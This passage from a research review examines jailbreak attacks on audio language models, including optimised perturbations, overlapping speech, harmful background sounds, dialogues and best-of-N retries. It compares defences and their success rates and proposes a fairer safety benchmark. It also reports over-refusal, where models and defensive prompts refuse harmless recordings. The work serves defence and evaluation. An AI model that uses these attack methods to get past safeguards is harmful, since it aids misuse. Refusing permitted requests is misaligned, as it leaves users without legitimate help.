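Another way to measure the effect of comprehension is to apply the same distortion to matching harmless requests. *SpeechJBB* (2026) does this for speech that switches between languages. When the speech switched languages instead of staying in one, compliance with harmless requests fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, and off-topic or uncomprehending responses to them rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Poorer comprehension alone should also have made harmful requests succeed less often, but their success rate rose from 16.4%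 to 20.9%. Switching languages therefore seems to weaken refusals, and the 4.5-point rise probably understates the effect.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A model that reacts to alarming words regardless of context can pass an easy test on harmless recordings, because those recordings contain nothing alarming. The same model may refuse many legitimate requests, a fault known as over-refusal.

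*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind SACRED-Bench) introduces a harder set of harmless recordings. Each recording combines a spoken line that sounds harmful with a background that makes it innocent. Talk of killing an enemy, for instance, would be innocent over the sounds of a video game. The benchmark has 50 background scenes from settings such as farms, kitchens and emergencies, with ten spoken lines for each. Changes to the speaker's gender, emotion and speed expand these 500 recordings to 3,000.

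Four language models voted on whether each combination was harmless, based on written versions of the speech and background. Human annotators then checked a tenth of the benchmark and judged 92.0% of the spoken lines harmful when heard alone and 95.3% of the full recordings harmless, so a few refusals may have been justified.

All 12 models refused some of the harmless recordings, from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8%, although it had wrongly flagged only 0.75% of the harmless recordings in SACRED-Bench. Refusing a request isn't the same as calling a recording unsuitable, but the gap is large enough to show that the easier SACRED-Bench recordings did not expose a real problem with over-refusal.

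Over-refusal fell in every model when the researchers added a written description of the background. The models could evidently use the context better in words than in sound, as in VoxSafeBench. Telling three models to analyse the background and the speech before answering also reduced over-refusal, from 43% to 18% in GPT-Audio's case. A system prompt that stressed safety raised refusals, in some cases to 100%.

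A low rate of over-refusal is only useful if the model still refuses harmful requests, so Yang, Chun and colleagues also played the spoken lines without their backgrounds. They combined the two results into one score, and each model's refusal rate on these lines can be calculated from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2-Audio both refused about 83%, so Gemini's extra refusals of harmless recordings did not make it safer. GPT-Audio-Mini refused only 20.2% of the harmless recordings, but it also refused only about 26% of the harmful lines.

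Poor hearing could explain part of Qwen2-Audio's apparently excellent result. The model may have understood that the background made the words innocent. However, it failed to flag a single harmful background sound in SACRED-Bench, so the background may instead have drowned out some of the speech. The over-refusal rate counts only refusals, so a confused answer scores as well as a helpful one. People rated the speech as highly intelligible, and the speech recogniser Whisper got only 2.64% of the words wrong, but Whisper transcribed the speech before the background was added. Playing the same lines over an unrelated background at the same volume would be a useful control. If refusals fell just as much, the model wouldn't be using the context.

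### Tests that a model can pass without listening

A model can also do well because the text reveals the answer, as it did in the image benchmarks that led to VLSBench. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in three tests of general audio understanding. One question, about the source of a "moo" sound, can be answered without the recording. They gave eight models the multiple-choice questions with and without the recordings. The last column below is the share of each test's above-chance accuracy that remained without audio.

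| Test | With audio | Without audio | Chance | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 65.1% | 45.0% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 72.1% | 41.9% |

Foo and colleagues emphasise that models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy without the audio. That figure overstates the problem because it includes answers that were right by chance. Still, the models kept 29% to 45% of their advantage over guessing, which is a lot for tests meant to measure hearing.

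The same study reports that only 3.0% to 4.2% of the questions that required audio needed the whole recording. For the rest, at least one fragment was enough. But each recording produced several fragments, and each fragment gave the model another chance to be right, as extra attempts do in a jailbreak test. A model that guessed independently and at random among four options for each of five fragments would get at least one right 76% of the time.

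For the condition without audio, Foo and colleagues omitted the recording rather than replacing it with silence, because earlier work had found that silence can change a model's output. Silence also changed model output in RedVox.

*ESCUCHA* (2026), a test of Spanish speech, has a similar weakness. A small text model given only the questions scored 41%, while random guessing would score 23%. With a transcript of the speech, the same model scored 60%, so the questions alone accounted for about half of its advantage over guessing. Audio mattered more clearly in *MedMosaic* (2026), a benchmark of medical recordings, where removing it substantially lowered the accuracy of all three models tested. But a drop in accuracy shows only that the audio helps, and the score without audio still has to be compared with chance.

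These tests measure understanding rather than safety, but the same check applies to compositional attacks. If a model refuses a typed question even without the recording, its refusal is no evidence that it heard anything harmful. VoxSafeBench guarded against this by giving only the words of each request to a text model and then to a human reviewer, and by rewriting or dropping any request that a cautious assistant might have refused or hedged on from the words alone.

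## Do defences against one kind of attack work against the other?

Testing defences is another way to find out whether perturbation and compositional attacks exploit the same weakness. If noise reduction stops perturbations but not compositional dialogues, the two attacks probably exploit different weaknesses, although the perturbations might just be more fragile. The evidence would be much stronger if another defence stopped the dialogues but not the perturbations.

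The way each defence works suggests what to expect:

| Defence | Optimised perturbation | Compositional attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise, filtering or compression | Should disrupt it | Should leave an audible scene intact |
| Text filter on a transcript | Should catch a request spoken in full | Should catch dialogue but miss background sound |
| Guard model that listens | Should catch a request spoken in full, unless the perturbation also fools the guard | Should catch harmful words and sounds |
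| Use of the model's internal vectors | Should work if the model still registers the harm | Should work on the same condition |

### Disturbing the signal

A perturbation attack uses gradient search to tune thousands of audio amplitudes together, so light filtering might break the attack while leaving the speech clear. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2-Audio. The perturbations succeeded on 79.5% of harmful spoken requests without a defence, and on 0.8% after a noise-reduction program cleaned the recordings.

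The cleaning only slightly reduced the model's performance on ordinary audio. Its score for useful answers fell from 6.77 to 6.28 out of 10, and its word error rate on clear speech rose from 2.6% to 3.4%. Adding white noise did more damage, raising the error rate to between 7.3% and 27.9%, depending on how loud the noise was. Djanibekov and colleagues count even a nonsensical response as a success for the defence, but the small drop in usefulness suggests that the model could still interpret most of the cleaned audio.

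Other filters gave mixed results. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, almost always stopped a perturbation optimised to make a model output "Hey Qwen". Noise reduction at full strength stopped a version re-recorded on a phone, but the original file still worked 70% of the time, whereas noise reduction defeated nearly every perturbation in the other study. Chen, Song and colleagues tested two common compression formats and added white noise as defences against AudioJailbreak, and concluded that audio models need more effective defences designed for them.

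No published study has put SACRED-Bench's recordings through the same filters. The prediction that they would still work after filtering is reasonable for dialogues, but a noise-reduction program might remove a harmful background sound. That would defeat an attack that depends on the model detecting the sound, but it would also make the model more likely to label the recording suitable for a child when a parent asks.

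Liao and colleagues came closest to testing this. They ran several defences, including their own, AEGIS, on Qwen2-Audio with the same three sets of recordings. The table shows the share of unsafe responses and, in the last column, the change in percentage points in how often the model refused harmless spoken requests.

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench selection | SACRED-Bench dialogues | Harmless requests refused |
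|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | – |
| ALMGuard | 13.09% | 22.73% | 43.55% | +12.0 |
| Transcription | 12.15% | 31.09% | 3.17% | +1.4 |
| Defensive prompt | 9.73% | 26.96% | 33.94% | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.43% | 6.13% | 26.91% | +41.6 |
| AEGIS | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.00% | +5.3 |

According to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026), ALMGuard's designers found that models base safety judgments on particular frequency bands, which differ from those they use to understand speech. ALMGuard alters the audio in the bands used for safety judgments to make a refusal more likely. It had no effect against the dialogues, as one would expect, because they attack the model through words and ALMGuard changes only the signal.

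But the comparison can't show whether ALMGuard would have stopped perturbation attacks, because it probably includes none. Liao and colleagues say that their three benchmarks cover signal-level perturbations, but they took only the "Origin" subset of AJailBench. That subset appears to be the base set, which *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), the paper that introduced AJailBench, describes as clean audio. The perturbed recordings are in a separate set.

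### Reading the words

Transcription had almost the opposite effect to a signal filter. When Whisper transcribed the recordings first, Qwen2-Audio's unsafe responses to the dialogues fell from 42.45% to 3.17%, so its safeguards worked against most of the dialogues when they were presented as text. The result also suggests that, at least for this model, a reported conversation is more persuasive as audio than as text.

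Yet transcription made no difference on AJailBench, and it nearly doubled unsafe responses to the JALMBench selection, which combines spelled-out words with plain requests in varied voices and languages. The likely reason for the increase is that Qwen2-Audio often fails to understand such recordings. A clean transcript would remove that difficulty, so the model would no longer give safe responses just because it had misunderstood the request.

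Transcripts should also help against many perturbations, because the voice in the recording usually still reads out the whole request. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) tested a text classifier on transcripts of AdvWave recordings, and it classified all of them correctly. Audio Flamingo 3, working directly from the audio, classified 32.2% correctly. The set seems to contain only attacks, so a classifier that called everything unsafe would also have scored 100%. Still, the result is evidence against the simple view that perturbations need a defence that works on the signal, while compositional attacks need one that understands meaning. A text filter may catch both, provided the words contain the harmful request.

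### Guards that listen

Background sounds leave nothing in a transcript, so AudioGuard adds a second classifier that works on the waveform and looks for cues such as gunfire or a child's voice. A rule then combines the two. In the simplest case, with one sound score $s$, one content score $c$ and a threshold $\tau$ for each, the guard acts when

$$s\ge\tau_s\quad\text{and}\quad c\ge\tau_c$$

One such rule might block sexual content spoken in a child's voice but treat the voice or the words differently on their own. Rules like this defend directly against composition in the first sense, where harmless parts combine into a harmful whole, but they cover only the combinations that someone thought to write down.

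On clips of harmful sounds without speech, AudioGuard was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for Gemini 3 and 72.0% for GPT-Audio. A second table in the paper lists those two models at 57.3% and 45.2% on what should be the same measure, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The test favours AudioGuard because Kang, Fang and Li dropped recordings that a transcript-only filter could flag.

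AudioGuard's lead was larger on speech that pairs a risky voice with risky content, scoring 83.2% to Gemini 3's 35.7%. To answer correctly, a model had to identify the speaker, sometimes by naming a celebrity, as well as judge the words. Gemini 3 judged the words correctly 93.4% of the time, so most of the gap is in recognising voices.

Yang and colleagues instead trained a single model, SALMONN-Guard, to judge the speech, background sound and typed question together. They fine-tuned it from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, so the fairest comparison is with that model before fine-tuning. The figures are attack success rates, except in the last row.

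| Test | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | SALMONN-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping speech | 99.78% | 12.93% |
| Harmful background sound | 100.00% | 5.16% |
| Dialogue | 87.02% | 14.08% |
| All of SACRED-Bench | 92.83% | 11.32% |
| One harmful word spelled aloud | 23.17% | 0.00% |
| Preset audio edits | 33.00% | 3.00% |
| Harmless recordings flagged | 1.25% | 0.00% |

The abstract gives an overall rate of about 20%, but no average of the three SACRED-Bench rates could be that high, because the highest is 14.08%, for dialogues. Even that rate overstates how often the model gave harmful answers. Only 2.15% of the dialogues drew one, and the other 11.93% were misunderstandings scored as successful attacks.

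Some of this may come from training on similar recordings. Yang and colleagues trained the guard on about 10,000 examples, and they made the harmful ones with the same three methods of composition as the test set. GPT-4o wrote new harmful instructions, and for each type of attack, the researchers excluded from the test the requests that had inspired the training prompts. The guard therefore can't have memorised the test requests, but it could have learned to recognise the format.

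That possibility is most serious for background sound. The paper doesn't describe any separation between the video sources used for training and testing, or say whether the harmless recordings contain background sounds. If they don't, a guard could score well by flagging any speech with background sound. Testing it on the same sentences over the noise of a busy kitchen or a football crowd would show whether it does this.

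Yang and colleagues argue that SALMONN-Guard's results of 0% and 3% on the two JALMBench attacks show general protection, since it was not trained on either attack. These results are encouraging, but the tests included no harmless requests with a word spelled aloud or with the same audio edits, so a guard that refused anything odd-sounding would have done just as well. Neither attack is an optimised perturbation, so SALMONN-Guard's performance against optimised perturbations is unknown.

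### One guard and one prompt on the same attacks

Feng and colleagues tried two defences on their ten open models: VoiceShield, a guard built on Whisper, and a system prompt with an instruction to be careful.

| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreak prompt read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
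| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best-of-N, varied voices | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best-of-N, signal edits | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the jailbreak prompts read aloud but well under half of the plain requests. It may be better at detecting jailbreak language than harmful subjects. It had little effect on the varied-voice attack. Most of those recordings were in languages other than English, which may have made them harder for VoiceShield to detect. The attack also had 20 tries, so VoiceShield had to block every version that would have worked.

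The defensive prompt made every attack less successful, but it also led to the refusal of almost half of the harmless requests. It eliminated 74% of successful attacks and 35% of the answers to harmless requests, while VoiceShield eliminated 33% and 16%. For both defences, the share of attacks stopped is about twice the share of harmless answers lost, so they are about equally precise relative to their effects, although Feng and colleagues consider VoiceShield more precise.

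The same kind of defence can also make a model less safe. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, a defensive prompt raised the rate of unsafe responses to the JALMBench selection from 16.70% to 26.96%. Results for text models are similarly uneven. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites two large comparisons, one of 19 attacks and nine defences and the other of nine attacks and nine defences, and neither found a defence that was best against every attack.

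### Using the model's own signals

A defence inside the model could work regardless of the type of attack, because by the middle layers speech, noise and typed text have all become vectors in one sequence. Liao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's vectors to separate harmless requests from successful attacks. The classifier could distinguish them in the middle and later layers, although the model's tendency to refuse stayed near zero. They call this the risk-to-refusal gap, and it is consistent with the earlier evidence that models often detect a sound without acting on it.

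AEGIS uses that signal. A small network reads a vector from a middle layer and produces a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1. In later layers, the defence changes each vector $h$ to

$$h+\alpha\, g\, B(A(h))$$

where $A$ and $B$ are small matrices trained to encourage refusal and $\alpha$ sets the strength. When $g$ is low, AEGIS leaves the model alone. This matters a good deal for harmless requests. On Qwen2-Audio, a version that intervened on every input raised refusals of harmless requests by 21.9 points instead of 5.3.

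Liao and colleagues tested AEGIS on six models in two ways. When the training data included other examples from the benchmark under test, unsafe responses fell from an average of 17.9% to 0.4%. When they trained on two benchmarks and tested on the third, the average was 2.6%. The 2.6% figure better indicates how AEGIS would handle an unfamiliar attack, but some results were much worse than that average. Voxtral Small still gave unsafe responses to 13.2% of the JALMBench selection, down from 22.8%.

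Although AEGIS was trained only on AJailBench and the JALMBench selection, it reduced unsafe responses to the dialogues from 42.45% to zero on Qwen2-Audio and from 26.4% to 0.4% on Voxtral Small. This suggests that a defence can stop dialogue attacks without training on examples of them, which makes SALMONN-Guard's result on dialogues easier to believe. There is no comparable evidence for overlapping speech or background sound, because Liao and colleagues used only the dialogues.

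AEGIS may also have reached a rate of zero by learning to treat any unusual recording as dangerous. The harmless training data consisted of synthetic speech reading ordinary requests and instructions, and the test for over-refusal also used single spoken requests. The same problem affects the risk-to-refusal gap, since a classifier could separate long, elaborate jailbreaks from short, harmless requests without detecting harm. Harmless two-person conversations with an indirect question would be the right control. Even on the existing test, Gemma 4's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 20.9%.

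*SARSteer* also intervenes on internal vectors. It adds text telling the model to refuse, measures how the vectors change, and applies that change when the model answers. It includes a step meant to protect harmless requests, but in the comparison it raised their refusal rate by 41.6 percentage points, to 78.4%.

Work on images may explain such side effects. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found that a refusal direction computed from text also works on images, but that images tend to lie along it whether or not they are harmful. At one layer of Gemma 3, strengthening the direction made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. Subtracting the average vector for randomly coloured images largely corrected this. With that correction, their method raised refusals of video jailbreaks by 59.4 points on Qwen3-VL. They did not test audio,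 which may need a similar correction.

Djanibekov and colleagues tried to defend against perturbations by finding the neurons that reacted most to the added noise and replacing their outputs with those from a clean recording of the same request. In the language model, replacing 5% of neuron outputs was enough to achieve a high defence rate. But this test used the original clean recordings, which the model always refused. A defender would have only a denoised copy. The method has no obvious counterpart for compositional attacks, because a harmful dialogue has no clean version to copy from.

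### Filtering the answer

A filter that checks the model's answer should work equally well however the attacker obtained it. Peng and colleagues tested this in JALMBench by using Llama Guard 3 to block harmful responses from 12 models. Their table of defences mislabels several attacks, so the table below uses each attack's success rate without a defence to match figures to attacks.

| Attack | Tries per request | No defence | Answers filtered | Share of successes removed |
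|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 1 | 21.5% | 0.4% | 98% |
| Nested story | 1 | 21.8% | 2.5% | 89% |
| One harmful word spelled aloud | 1 | 45.4% | 11.2% | 75% |
| Stock jailbreak template | 1 | 22.8% | 8.9% | 61% |
| Examples of harmful answers first | 3 | 42.3% | 24.4% | 42% |
| Audio edits | 18 | 54.2% | 37.8% | 30% |
| Best-of-N | 600 | 88.9% | 72.9% | 18% |
| AdvWave, black-box | Up to 30 | 96.2% | 81.0% | 16% |
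| Persuasive rewording | 40 | 90.4% | 82.1% | 9% |
| Average | | 53.7% | 35.7% | 34% |

The filter removed most of the successes of every attack that had a single try, but only a minority for every attack that had more tries. The type of attack seems to matter much less than the number of tries. To stop an attack, a filter has to catch every harmful answer the attack produces. If it misses one in ten, an attack that produces 20 harmful answers has an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

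Errors by the judge add to the effect. If GPT-4o mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, Llama Guard will probably let it through, and the attack counts as a success. The filter may therefore work better against the attacks that make many tries than these figures suggest.

Even an imperfect filter makes attacks harder. Best-of-N attacks that still succeeded against a commercial Microsoft filter needed an average of 118 rounds, compared with 58 without it. Filtering answers also had little effect on the models' accuracy in a spoken quiz, whereas the most effective defensive prompt lowered it by up to 6.3%.

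Filtering answers can't help with SACRED-Bench's permission questions. If a parent asks whether a recording is suitable for a child and the model wrongly approves it, the reply contains nothing harmful, so only a safeguard that also processes the recording could detect the mistake. Peng and colleagues did not run the filter against AdvWave's white-box mode, so the filter's effect on optimised perturbations is untested here too.

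### Why a fixed test set flatters a defence

Most of these studies play a defended model recordings that somebody made before the defence existed. Let $\alpha_D(a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against a model with defence $D$, let $a_0$ be the attack in the test set, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be all the attacks that the threat model allows. Then

$$\alpha_D(a_0)\le\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\alpha_D(a)$$

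A fixed test measures how well a defence stops the attacks included in that test. An attacker who learns about the defence will choose a different attack, so the defence's security depends on how well it stops attacks chosen in response to it.

Replaying successful attacks can make a useless defence look effective. Best-of-N's successful recordings worked only 15% of the time when replayed on Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a defence that did nothing would have appeared to cut the success rate from 100% to 15%.

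Filters against perturbations are especially vulnerable to this problem. A perturbation may be fragile only to changes its maker didn't expect. AudioJailbreak's perturbations, for example, were fragile to room echoes until the search took echoes into account. The 99.2% that Djanibekov and colleagues report for noise reduction comes from perturbations optimised against the undefended model. They argue that a defence that withstands an attacker with full access to the model must also withstand weaker attackers, but their attacker didn't take the defence into account.

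For this reason, computer security researchers judge a defence by adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of that defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models this way. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Those defences were for text models, but there is little reason to expect audio defences to do better. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no adaptive attacks, as do Feng and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues report none against SALMONN-Guard.

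Adaptive testing makes defences harder to rank. Nasr and colleagues chose a suitable attack for each defence and warn that their results aren't necessarily comparable across defences. A fixed set of attacks tests every defence the same way, and failures on it are informative. If VoiceShield misses varied voices that nobody designed to evade it, a determined attacker will do at least as well. The low rates for SALMONN-Guard, AEGIS and noise reduction are much less reliable, because each is only a minimum for what an attacker who knows the defence could achieve.

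## What a fair benchmark for audio models would contain

Researchers have already built most of the parts that a fair benchmark would need, but in separate projects with different aims, and nobody has yet combined them. JALMBench, by Peng and colleagues, covers the widest range of attacks. RedVox, by Savoldi and colleagues, uses recordings of human voices in five languages. AOR-Bench, by Yang, Chun and colleagues, tests whether models refuse harmless recordings.

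### Existing benchmarks

*Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao et al., 2025) applies 20 preset edits to 4,700 spoken requests, changing features such as speed, pitch, accent and background noise. It also combines edits to make 32 versions of each of 262 requests. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu et al., 2025) converts 972 harmful requests into 24 forms that use text, speech, images and video, alone or together. *AudioTrust* (Li, Shen et al., 2025) treats safety as one of several aspects of trustworthiness. *Omni-SafetyBench* lists AudioTrust's safety part as 600 recordings scored by a language model. Dashes in the table mark points that this listing doesn't cover.

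| Benchmark | Attacks | Voices and languages | Tries per request | Harmless items | Comprehension check | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JALMBench | Eight, including stories, edits and searched rewording | Synthetic English; plain requests also in nine languages and by six human speakers | 1 to 600 | None | None | GPT-4o |
| AJailBench | Text jailbreaks read aloud; searched audio edits | Synthetic English, four accents | 1, or a search | None | Of the recording, not the model | Refusal phrases; GPT-4o |
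| Jailbreak-AudioBench | Preset edits, single and combined | Synthetic English | 1 or 32 | None | None | Llama Guard 3, with a minimum length |
| AudioTrust (safety part) | – | – | – | – | – | Language model |
| Omni-SafetyBench | Same requests in 24 forms | Synthetic English | 1 | None | Every item | Vote of five models |
| SACRED-Bench | Overlapping speech, background sound, dialogue | Mostly synthetic English | 1 | 400 recordings | One attack type, one model | Yes-or-no answers; Gemini 2.5 Pro |
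| RedVox | None; plain harmful requests | Human, five languages | 1 | None | Every response | GPT-5.5 |
| AOR-Bench | None; harmless speech that sounds harmful | Synthetic | 1 | All 3,000 recordings | None | Refusals only |

None of the main attack sets contains a perturbation optimised with gradients, and SACRED-Bench alone combines attacks with harmless recordings.

Nearly all of this work also tests only one exchange. Peng and colleagues noticed that some models answered a harmful request with little more than "Sure", and suspect that a second message would have drawn out more. Feng and colleagues describe newer tests that put a harmful instruction in the middle of a conversation or let a voice assistant operate other software. A first version of a fair benchmark could reasonably leave these out, provided its designers don't claim that it covers them.

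### What developers publish

Savoldi and colleagues read the model cards, technical reports and papers for 38 speech-capable models, four of them proprietary. Only 11 have a documented safety evaluation that names the languages covered. For three more, the documentation discusses safety without naming the languages, and the other 24 have no documented evaluation. Only three of the 38 have any reported testing outside English: SeaLLMs-Audio, the English and Korean model Raon Speech, and Phi-4-multimodal, which Microsoft tested in eight languages on data it has not released.

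A well-documented model can still be unsafe. Phi-4-multimodal is among the best documented of the 38 models, yet up to 44% of its responses in RedVox were harmful or controversial.

The survey recorded languages, types of input and methods of evaluation. To compare two models, a reader would also need to know how many times each request was tried, how often the judge was wrong, and how many harmless recordings each model refused. A standard benchmark would give developers a fixed set of figures to publish.

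### Threat models and shared requests

A single test can't represent every attacker, so a fair benchmark needs several tracks, each with a written threat model of the kind Chouldechova and colleagues call for. Yang and colleagues wrote one for SACRED-Bench, but they count a model failing to notice harm and a model giving harmful help as the same kind of success for the attacker. Three tracks would cover most published attacks on audio models.

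| Track | What the attacker has | Perturbation attack | Compositional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | The target's responses, and any open model | Built on open models, then sent to the target | Dialogue, sound or image with an indirect question |
| Full access | The target's weights | Gradient search on the target | The same, chosen with the help of the model's probabilities |
| Bystander | A loudspeaker near somebody else's device | Optimised to survive echoes | A sound that changes the meaning of the user's request |

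Outsiders can test closed models in the first and third tracks, but only the developer can run the second. An attack in the bystander track succeeds when the assistant does something the user didn't ask for, so its success rate shouldn't be averaged with rates of harmful help.

Within a track, both attack families should be tested on the same harmful goals. Otherwise, a difference in success might come from one family's goals being easier. Omni-SafetyBench shows that using the same goals is practical on a large scale, since it derives every version, whatever the medium, from the same 972 requests. VITA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 5% of the requests it understood when they came in a single medium, and to 37% when they came as sound, pictures and text together. The choice of topics is unlikely to explain that difference.

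Making equivalent versions takes work. Omni-SafetyBench used two language models to check whether each generated picture or video still showed what the request was about, and only 77% passed the first time. The researchers regenerated the failures and settled the last 96 cases by hand. The benchmark doesn't test composition in the first sense, where harm appears only when the inputs are combined, because its mixed forms repeat the harmful content in both sound and picture.

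Some goals can't be expressed in every form. For example, a harmful background sound may have no equivalent spoken request. These goals are worth testing separately, so that the comparison between families uses only goals that exist in both.

The list also has to be free of near-duplicates, which make a test look larger than it is. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi et al., 2026), a collection of attacks on vision-language models, merged requests from four benchmarks with 747 new ones. At a loose threshold, its similarity measure flagged 8.2% of the combined list but also grouped requests with different meanings, so the researchers used a stricter threshold. People could check a list of about 300 requests for duplicates by reading them all.

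### Equal tries and success curves

Every attack needs a baseline in which the tester sends the plain spoken request as many times as the attack sends edited versions. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Audio complied with 0.7% of their 262 requests when each original recording was sent once, and with 8.4% when success on any of 32 edited versions counted. Sending each original 32 times could have given anything from 0.7%, if the same few requests always succeed, to about 20%, if every request has the same small chance on each try. The published figures therefore don't show whether the edits helped.

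A single budget is also too little information. Testers should publish a curve that shows the share of requests with at least one success after one try, five, 20 and so on. For attacks that don't learn from their failures, one long run is enough to estimate the whole curve. Suppose a request gets $n$ tries and $c$ of them succeed. The chance that a random selection of $k$ of those tries includes a success is

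$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If an attack succeeds on a request in two of 20 tries, its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in five tries is 45%. Averaging this estimate over all requests gives one point on the curve. If an attack learns from its failures, its tries have to run in order, and the tester records the try on which each request first succeeded.

A second curve should plot success against cost, including preparation time and computation on private copies of models.

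### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. Two models receive the same 300 requests under the same attack. Against Model A, the attack succeeds half the time on each of 60 requests and never on the other 240. Against Model B, it succeeds 4% of the time on every request. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Tries per request | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
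| 1 | 10% (7–14%) | 4% (2–7%) | B |
| 5 | 19% (15–24%) | 18% (14–23%) | No clear difference |
| 20 | 20% (16–25%) | 56% (50–61%) | A |
| 100 | 20% (16–25%) | 98% (96–99%) | A |

Model B is clearly safer with one try and clearly worse with 20. A benchmark that allowed exactly five tries would show only a tie.

The curves would also help developers choose a fix. Model A's curve flattens at 20%, which suggests that its safety training missed a limited set of requests. Model B's keeps rising, so its developers need to make refusals more reliable for all kinds of requests, or limit how often one user can repeat a request.

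### What counts as a success

A fair benchmark should judge all attacks that seek harmful help by whether the response is harmful, usable, and about the attacker's goal. Looser criteria can give opposite results. *Audio Jailbreak*, the paper that introduced AJailBench, reports that after the recordings were altered with edits found by search, all five models tested gave a larger share of responses without a stock refusal phrase, but a smaller share that GPT-4o judged to violate policy. For GPT-4o's own responses, the first share rose from 23.5% to 31.4%, while the second fell from 35.0% to 24.9%.

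The answers also became less relevant, so the edits may have made the models ramble more than help. The fall in violations is uncertain, though. The violation figures for unedited recordings match those for the full set of 1,495, but the refusal figures don't, which suggests that the two measures used different samples. The disagreement between judges is clearer on the full set, where SALMONN avoided a refusal phrase only 13.7% of the time, yet GPT-4o found policy violations in 57.7% of its responses.

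Cheng and colleagues counted a harmful response only if it was longer than 50 words. This excludes empty agreement, but it also excludes short answers that contain exactly what the attacker wanted. A better benchmark would classify every response as harmful help, a harmless answer, a refusal, or a misunderstanding. Questions about whether a recording is suitable for a child should have their own score, because misunderstanding the audio makes a model look worse on them but better on requests for harmful help.

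### Checking what the model understood

For each item in Omni-SafetyBench, Pan and colleagues ask the model a separate, harmless question about what it perceives. Five language models then compare its description with the original request. The attack success rate counts only the items that the model understood:

$$\frac{\text{harmful and understood}}{\text{understood}}$$

Like the method of Aloufi and colleagues, this one has the drawback that each model gets a different set of items. Testers should therefore also publish the comprehension rate and the success rate on all items. When comparing two models, they could add the result for items that both understood.

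A fair benchmark also needs a rule for scoring models that refuse to describe something harmful. Yang and colleagues counted such refusals as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro had heard the recording. That seems right if the refusal mentions what was wrong with the recording, but a refusal that gives no such detail is more ambiguous.

Some recordings are too long for the models to process. In JALMBench, the attack that puts three examples of harmful answers before the request lasts 330 seconds on average, which is often over the limit, and it worked less well than with fewer examples. Without a comprehension check, readers could mistake this failure for resistance to the attack.

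### Harmless counterparts and the judge

Each harmful recording should have a harmless counterpart in the same format. A dialogue about faking reviews might be paired with one about writing honest ones, with the same kind of indirect question after each. The counterpart to a perturbation attack would be a harmless request with a similar perturbation. Feng and colleagues tested 100 harmless requests, which is more than most studies do, but only as plain speech, so their results can't show whether a defence would refuse a harmless request made through a story or in an unusual voice.

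When the harm depends on a sound, the judge needs to know about that sound. Savoldi and colleagues gave their judge transcripts because models that judge audio directly still perform poorly. A transcript leaves out sounds such as gunshots, but the benchmark's makers know what they put in each recording and can give the judge a written description.

People should then check the judge separately for each combination of attack and model. If they read 50 responses that the judge flagged as harmful and agree with every flag, up to 6% of its flags could still be wrong, at the 95% confidence level. Reading 50 responses for each of ten attacks on ten models means reading 5,000, which takes about 83 hours at a minute each. They should also read a sample of unflagged responses. This is a lot of work for a university group, but not for a company that sells a voice assistant.

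A vote among several judges, as in Pan and colleagues' Omni-SafetyBench, reduces random errors but not errors the judges share. None of the judges should be a model under test. In Omni-SafetyBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both one of the five judges and one of the 11 models evaluated.

### Voices, rooms and languages

Averages across models can hide the effect of a speaker's accent. In JALMBench, plain requests succeeded 22.1% of the time on average in both American and British accents. But SALMONN's rate fell from 38.6% in the American accent to 19.1% in the British one, while Spirit LM's rose from 27.2% to 39.8%. A benchmark with only one of these accents would have ranked the two models differently depending on which it used.

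Language also affects the results. Across the eight models in RedVox, 5.1% of responses in English were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other four languages. In JALMBench, switching languages lowered the attack success rate, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training in those languages. The two results may not conflict, since a newer model that understands Spanish well enough to answer can also give harmful answers in Spanish. Checking comprehension in every language would help test this explanation.

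Testers should include some recordings of real people and play some of the benchmark's audio through loudspeakers in several real rooms. Perturbations built without allowing for echoes have failed completely when played this way. Attacks that use background sounds or overlapping voices might also lose some of their effect. Testers should report results for room playback and uploaded files separately, because the two involve different attackers.

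### Hidden items and honest intervals

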